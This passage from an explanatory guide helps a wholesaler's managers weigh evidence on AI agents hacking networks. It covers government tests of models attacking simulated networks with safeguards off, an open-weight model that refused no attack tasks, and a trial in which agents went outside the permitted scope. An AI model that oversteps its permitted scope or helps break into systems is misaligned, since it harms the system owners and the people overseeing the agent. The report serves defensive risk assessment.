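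The recent evidence best fits a delay between models gaining an ability and criminals using it. Criminals would plausibly wait until someone packaged the ability into a cheap, ready-made tool, and the NCSC describes such tools. In AISI's comparison, open-weight models trailed the leading ones by four to five months. The interval between the models that RAND retested and the rise in September is about the same, though that could easily be a coincidence.

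Under-detection can't fully explain the lack of reported attacks by agents. Ransomware victims usually find out from the attackers, so companies would have noticed a large wave of successful ransomware attacks. Espionage and quiet data theft are easier to miss, so a lack of reports is only weak evidence that agents aren't carrying them out. Decoy servers would help to measure attempted attacks without relying on victims' reports. Employees have no reason to use a decoy, so nearly every connection to one is suspicious.

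Some of SaferAI's experts argued that other bottlenecks could include negotiating with victims, laundering money or being accepted by a ransomware developer. The price criminals charge each other for access to a company would be a useful sign of such a bottleneck. If agents make break-ins cheap but something else limits the gangs, that price should fall without a similar rise in ransoms.

Better defence would show up as a widening gap between companies that install patches and those that don't. The NCSC believes that organisations could have prevented nearly every incident it has seen by following established good practice, which suggests that the benefits of faster patching go to those who install the patches. A record number of published fixes may even harm the rest, because attackers can use each fix to find the flaw it repairs.

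Several of these explanations could be partly right, and they imply different changes to the wholesaler's estimate. If the effect is only delayed, the managers have reason to raise the estimated number of attempts before the wholesaler sees any increase. If the main obstacle lies after the break-in, most of the estimate can stay as it is. If defenders are keeping up, the change depends on how long the wholesaler takes to update its ordering application, which the managers can check in their own records.

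## Using the result in decisions

The wholesaler's managers can act before they know why attacks lagged behind the tests. They estimate the yearly loss from ransomware at about $1 million on average, with a 90% range from $78,000 to $3.4 million. Some measures are worth paying for anywhere in that range.

### Which decisions depend on the number

A security measure pays for itself if it costs less than the loss it prevents. To find the expected yearly loss at which it breaks even, managers divide its yearly cost by the share of that loss it removes.

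| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of expected loss removed | Worth buying if the expected loss is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing updates to the ordering application within a day | $20,000 | 50% | $40,000 |
| Taking the application's staff pages off the internet | $10,000 | 20% | $50,000 |
| Having a security team watch the network day and night | $300,000 | 50% | $600,000 |

The first two measures break even below the bottom of the range, so the managers can go ahead with both without a better estimate. Even if faster patching removed only a quarter of the loss, it would still pay for itself at any loss above $80,000.

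Stricter access controls and better logging usually belong in the same group. After testing Claude Mythos Preview, AISI recommended both, along with regular updates and Cyber Essentials, a British scheme of basic security controls. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI, so they are useful no matter how many criminals adopt it. A faulty update can stop orders, as an attack can, so the wholesaler should test each update on a copy of the application first.

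Whether round-the-clock monitoring is worthwhile depends on the expected loss. At $1 million, it looks worthwhile because it would cost $300,000 and save $500,000. But if faster patching has already halved the expected loss to $500,000, monitoring would save only $250,000, which is less than its cost. The managers should therefore take the cheaper measures first and recalculate the expected loss before considering monitoring.

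Insurance premiums are normally higher than the average payout, so insurance makes sense mainly when one bad incident could close the company. To decide whether to buy it, the managers need to know how likely an incident is in a given year (about 29% on their middle guesses) and how much of a $4.5 million loss they could pay from reserves.

An insurer's quote is also evidence about the risk. Under the same guesses, a policy that covered every incident in full would pay out about $518,000 a year on average. If an insurer offers it for $100,000, either the insurer expects far fewer incidents or the policy excludes more than the managers have noticed.

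The decision to accept a risk is the most sensitive to the estimate. Suppose the board accepts any risk below $250,000 a year. It would have accepted this one at the original $216,000, but not at $518,400, the estimate with more attacks and some use of AI. The first two measures in the table would reduce that to about $207,000 (518,400 × 0.5 × 0.8). The board could then accept the remaining risk, but only until a set date, because the number of attacks is still a guess.

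### The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy

In its advice of 1 December 2026, the NCSC called for a fresh look at any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier and set three technical priorities, which KBY Technologies describes in order:

1. **Systems connected to the internet.** Disconnect those that don't need to be online, and move many of the rest behind a login system or a company's private network. Patch what remains "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor it continuously.
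2. **Old systems.** Replace or remove any internet-facing system that staff can't scan, patch or monitor. Until then, assume that an attacker may already control it.
3. **Everything else.** Use passkeys, which replace passwords with a key stored on a device, or at least require a second proof of identity. Keep tested backups, rehearse the response to an incident and remove unsupported software.

For each system that stays online, the NCSC asks whether the organisation knows the system is exposed, maintains it quickly enough, can detect suspicious activity on it, and can isolate and recover it. KBY Technologies suggests first listing every service reachable from the internet, naming an owner for each, and marking any that staff can't patch within a day.

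Most of this advice would hold even if the experiment had shown less. The NCSC acknowledges that the advice isn't new, and its *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) had already told organisations to get ready for a wave of patches. Zero Energy is rather weak evidence for the first priority, because a router fault let the models bypass the outward-facing machines. The AI-assisted attacks the NCSC has seen since September are a better argument for it, because they all used known weaknesses.

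A company has enough reason to reassess its risk if an assumption about attackers in its old analysis is no longer safe. It may find that its risk has fallen if it has removed its exposed systems since 2025. The NCSC thinks AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what attackers want, so most companies can keep their list of scenarios and revise the probabilities.

Some of the advice needs more evidence than Zero Energy provides. Patching within hours rather than days is worth the extra cost only if attackers exploit flaws that quickly, which the experiment didn't measure. The NCSC also considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, especially those that don't meet official security standards. A model that beat a carefully secured network could probably beat some poorly secured ones, but "a proportion" could mean 1%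 or 50%.

The NCSC adds that such attacks would probably be detectable. AISI says its results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, so a company that relies on alerts should test them.

### Published tests and tests of one's own systems

Published tests are free to read, and the testers often have access that a company could not buy, such as leading models with their safeguards off. However, the tested networks may differ from the company's own. Zorz quotes AISI's remark that a network without cloud services, like Zero Energy, is "unusual today". A company whose staff log in through a cloud provider can learn from Zero Energy that models solve hard problems, but not much about how secure its own logins are.

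If a company runs its own test, the staff time to build the lab and read the logs would probably cost more than the agent's fees. At $168 a run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 50 runs would cost $8,400. A company can also buy test scenarios instead of building its own. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, and custom ones for particular attack paths or technology.

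A useful test can be small. In *Pentest Tests* (2026), agents get 15 minutes to obtain a secret key from a cluster of machines running Kubernetes, a common system for managing software. Each scenario contains one configuration mistake. The tests began in March 2026, and by mid-June the tester had added 15 more models, two of them running locally. A firm that uses Kubernetes could learn more from a test like this than from a far more expensive range without Kubernetes.

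Before testing its own systems, a company needs written permission from everyone who owns part of them. The wholesaler may own its servers while a supplier runs the ordering application and another firm hosts the backups. The permission should name the systems that the agent may attack. The lab should block access to all others, since agents in Yu's trial often went outside the permitted scope. The company should also check that the model's provider allows such testing.

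Testing a copy is much safer than testing the live network, but it can't show whether staff would notice an attack. To test that, the wholesaler could hire human testers to attack the live network within agreed limits, and keep the agent in the lab. It should protect the results of both tests, because attackers could use them to break in.

An experiment is worth running only if its result could change a decision. The wholesaler will patch faster whatever another test finds, and its decision about monitoring depends more on the number of attacks than on the step it tested. It would do better to spend the money for another test on finding out how often criminals attack similar firms.

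### Setting a review date

AISI ran the tests in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with the models' safeguards off, so a company needs to know when attackers will have an equally capable model without safeguards. It can roughly estimate that date from the lag between closed and open-weight models.

AISI measures how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding an earlier closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. On simulated networks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of seven months. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

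AISI warned in July that these results didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the big jump that closed models had made in April. At first, a NIST test gave reason to doubt that they would. NIST tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on turning known flaws into exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target. It succeeded on none of 41 samples, while the most capable models averaged 20.

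Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better in a different kind of test. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares this open-weight model, which Moonshot published in November, with a closed model from about five months earlier, in June. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate network called Doing Life in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, which Mythos 5 never completed. Neither model broke into Zero Energy.

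The five-month figure is approximate, because each model made only ten attempts. The evidence about safeguards is clearer. Kimi refused none of AISI's tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42.

According to Maier (2026), Moonshot said in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the files. This may be true, since breaking into a network also takes other skills. But a company shouldn't put off its review because a developer makes such a claim.

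The last of the three models that AISI tested on Zero Energy came out in November 2026. A lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between March and June 2027, within the NCSC's estimate of 2027. An equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two successful models, could arrive sooner. Attackers who can get round a closed model's safeguards don't have to wait for an open-weight equivalent, while others may need months after its release to adopt it.

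The review should come early enough for the company to act on it. The wholesaler's earliest likely date is March, and it needs about six weeks to change how it installs updates, so it can schedule the review for mid-January. A company that needs six months to replace an old system should start now, because the work will take longer than the shortest lag that AISI has measured. After the first review, one every four months would keep pace with that lag.

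Some events should bring the review forward:

- An open-weight model passes a test that only closed models had passed. For the wholesaler, the obvious one is Zero Energy.
- A second developer matches the leading model. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview about a month after Anthropic unveiled it, which shortened the head start that defenders had expected.
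- Criminals begin using a ready-made tool that automates a step in the company's attack chain.
- An attacker gets into the company, one of its suppliers or a similar firm.
- The company puts a new system online, merges with another firm or finds that it can't restore a backup.
- A tester corrects a result that the company used in its estimate.

A slightly higher score from a new model doesn't justify an early review, especially on a step where the company already assumes attackers usually succeed.

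### Judging someone else's claim

Managers will see many more claims about AI and hacking than they can investigate. These questions are enough to sort most of them:

1. What did the model have to do, on what target and from what starting point?
2. Which harness, budget and safeguards did the tester use?
3. How many times did the tester run it, and on how many targets?
4. How did the tester decide that an attack had succeeded?
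5. What was the baseline?
6. Does the tester sell something that the result makes more attractive?
7. Has the tester revised the result?
8. Which of our own estimates would it change?

Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index is a good example to practise on. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the company's tests of 18 models, half American and half Chinese. Each model's index is the average of two scores. The first measures how well the model finds flaws in software without seeing the source code, and the second measures how far it gets through a seven-stage attack on a company-style network, with and without a stolen login. Claude Mythos scored 74 and 86, for an index of 80. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Grok-4.5 came second with an index of 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol third with 46.

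The number of models that succeed depends on whether they start with a stolen login. Booz Allen reports that only one of the 18 models could carry out a whole attack, but also that four took full control of the network. These figures are consistent if a "whole attack" has to begin without a stolen login, which only Mythos managed. The figure of four is more relevant to a company whose staff reuse passwords.

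The harness matters even more. The ranking comes from models that issued one command at a time, without a harness or other supporting software, a restriction that few attackers would accept. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, but it rivalled Mythos when Booz Allen gave it an attack harness. A company therefore can't assume that a low-ranked model is harmless, or that Mythos would stay first if every model had a harness. Booz Allen concludes that the unit of risk is the whole system of model, harness and tools.

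On the third question, The Next Web reports that Mythos took administrator control "on every attempt" when it had a stolen login. The strength of that result depends on the number of attempts. For example, three successes in three attempts would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 29%.

Booz Allen did better on the fourth question, because it relied on logs instead of the models' own reports. But The Next Web points out that Booz Allen's report gives nine leading models a score of zero on a real, previously unknown flaw, then credits Anthropic's models with spotting it. A company shouldn't rely on either statement until Booz Allen explains the difference. The index also has no baseline outside the models, so it doesn't measure uplift.

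Booz Allen has a commercial interest. It released the index alongside Vellox Labs Guile, a product for disrupting attacks by AI, and said that its countermeasures had cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. A buyer should ask how successful the attackers were without them, and whether the attacking agents could adapt to the defence. The commercial interest doesn't make the test results wrong, and the harness result even undermines the ranking that Booz Allen was promoting, though either could frighten a buyer into wanting the product.

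Anyone quoting the ranking should check which version it comes from. Booz Allen later added tests of newer models, whose results replace some of the original ones.

The index gives the wholesaler's managers reason to assume that moderately skilled criminals could get good results from a cheaper model with a good harness. It doesn't justify changing the managers' estimate of how many attacks the company faces. They can also keep their estimate of the chance of gaining administrator rights, because they already gave their own agent a realistic harness.

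### The wholesaler's risk-register entry

A risk register is a company's list of its risks, with an owner and an action for each. The wholesaler's entry might look like this, using the made-up figures from its test and estimate.

| Field | Entry, 10 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk | Criminals encrypt the ordering and delivery servers and demand a ransom |
| Finding | On copies of our machines, an AI agent gained administrator rights in 90% of runs; the existing tool did so in 30% |
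| Estimate it changes | Chance that an intruder using a model gains administrator rights: up from 0.5 to 0.8. Average for all intruders: 0.6 |
| Range | Average intruder: 0.50 to 0.72. Expected annual loss: about $1 million, with a 90% range of $78,000 to $3.4 million |
| Main assumption | A third of attackers use a model for this step, and attacks double to 24 a year. We have tested neither |
| Action | Install application updates within a day. Take staff pages offline. Fix the settings the agent exploited and rerun the test. Postpone the decision on monitoring |
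| Owner | Head of IT |
| Review date | 15 January 2027, or earlier if a listed event occurs |

The assumption needs its own row because it has a bigger effect than the finding. Using the middle guesses, the expected loss would be $432,000 with 24 attacks a year and no use of AI at this step. The lab result adds $86,400, or one-sixth of the $518,400 total. If the managers recorded only the finding and the total, a later reader would probably attribute the whole increase to the lab result.

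The managers also can't expect to work out the yearly rate of attacks from their own logs by January. In five weeks they would see about one serious attempt if the yearly rate is 12 and about two if it is 24, too small a difference to tell the rates apart. They should ask their insurer for figures from many similar firms and bring them to the review with the results of the rerun. If the agent now fails on most of the repaired machines, the managers should lower the 0.8, since it describes settings the company no longer uses.
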